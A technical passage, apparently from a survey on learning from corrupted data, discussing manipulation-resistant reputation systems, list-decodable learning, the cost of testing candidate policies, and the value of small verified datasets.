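The first term is the regret the honest users would incur if they knew one another and pooled their data. The second corresponds to the regret from choosing from a list. If the users form 1/α groups with unrelated tastes, a new user has to find out which group to join, and Christiano notes that this alone adds regret of √(k·log(1/α)). In the algorithm, each expert learns which users to advise and gradually stops advising those it serves badly, without the groups ever being listed explicitly.

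*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies users who must decide whether to deal with one another. In one example, a user who does a favour loses 1 and gives the other person an average benefit of 1 + g. The protocol guarantees that, with any number of dishonest users, the average honest user gains at least αgk minus a loss of order ρk^(2/3)/α after k rounds per user, where ρ is the largest possible benefit. The loss per round vanishes as k grows, but with α = 10%, g = 1 and ρ = 2, the gain exceeds the loss only after about eight million rounds per user, ignoring constants. A lower bound shows that honest users must together lose at least order ρ√k for each dishonest user.

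None of these results gives a list-decodable theorem for decision processes. In Christiano's work on experts, each user sees the results of every choice, whereas a reinforcement learner sees only the consequences of the action it took. Awerbuch and Kleinberg allow this limited feedback, but only for one-step decisions.

### Testing the candidates

A list becomes useful once the learner can find out which policy on it is good. The most direct way is to run each policy in the real environment and measure its return correctly. Suppose an episode earns between 0 and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, if each of L policies runs for

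2H²·log(2L/δ)/η²

episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every average return is within η/2 of the policy's value. The policy with the highest average then falls short of the best one on the list by at most η.

For a horizon of 100, four candidates, an accuracy of 5 and a failure probability of 5%, this takes about 4,100 episodes per policy, or 16,000 in total. With a million candidates, it would take only about 14,000 episodes per policy, but 14 billion in total. The learner can often stop testing bad policies early, but it still has to run every candidate at least once.

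Testing works in the example where a learner that doesn't know ε sees a rare arm with a perfect record. The arm's true reward is always 1 or always 0, so the list has two policies, and one trusted trial of the arm shows which is right. Testing is impractical in the example with a million candidates. If the list has one policy for each action of a bandit, testing it amounts to ordinary online learning with clean rewards, and the old dataset contributes nothing.

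The tests must be free of corruption. An adversary that can falsify the returns of a fraction ε of all test episodes can concentrate on one of L equally tested policies and shift that policy's average return by up to εLH. With four policies, 1% corruption and a horizon of 100, the shift is 4, and the learner may choose a policy that is worse by that amount. A faulty sensor causes the same problem, because the household robot would also get a perfect score in the shower during testing.

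A learner can sometimes use a list of candidates without choosing one. The method in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) can train a classifier from a short list of reference distributions, even if only one is suitable. A list-decoding algorithm might supply such a list.

### Verified records instead of test runs

Verified records have an advantage over test episodes when each episode is a single decision. If the treatments in the records were assigned at random, every record helps evaluate all L candidate policies, because each policy would have chosen either the treatment given or the other one. The number of records needed therefore grows only with log L, whereas the total number of test episodes grows with L·log L.

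This advantage disappears over long horizons. With two actions and 20 steps, a deterministic policy matches a randomly chosen sequence of actions in about one in a million episodes. If the list of policies is short and the horizon is long, running each policy usually takes fewer episodes.

The value of a small verified dataset depends on how much the learner can already infer from the untrusted data. In the hospital example with 1,000 kinds of patient, the untrusted records do not help at all, however many there are, and one verified outcome shows which treatment is better for that kind of patient only. If n verified records fall on random kinds of patient and the learner guesses for the rest, it chooses the better treatment on average for a fraction 1 − e^(−n/1000)/2 of the kinds. It takes about 220 verified records to reach 60%, and about 1,600 to reach 90%.

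Now suppose the false records come from whole hospitals and the learner has narrowed the possibilities to three policies, one of them correct. If each wrong policy chooses the wrong treatment for half of the kinds of patient, a random verified record has a one-half chance of ruling it out. After ten records, the probability that either wrong policy remains is below 0.2%. Once both are ruled out, the learner chooses correctly for all 1,000 kinds of patient, including the 990 or more for which it has no verified record.

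With enough verified data on everything a good policy does, a learner can ignore the untrusted data, and the lower bound on performance loss no longer applies. A small verified dataset or a limited number of test runs removes the bound only if the learner can already use the untrusted data to produce a short list of policies that includes a near-optimal one.
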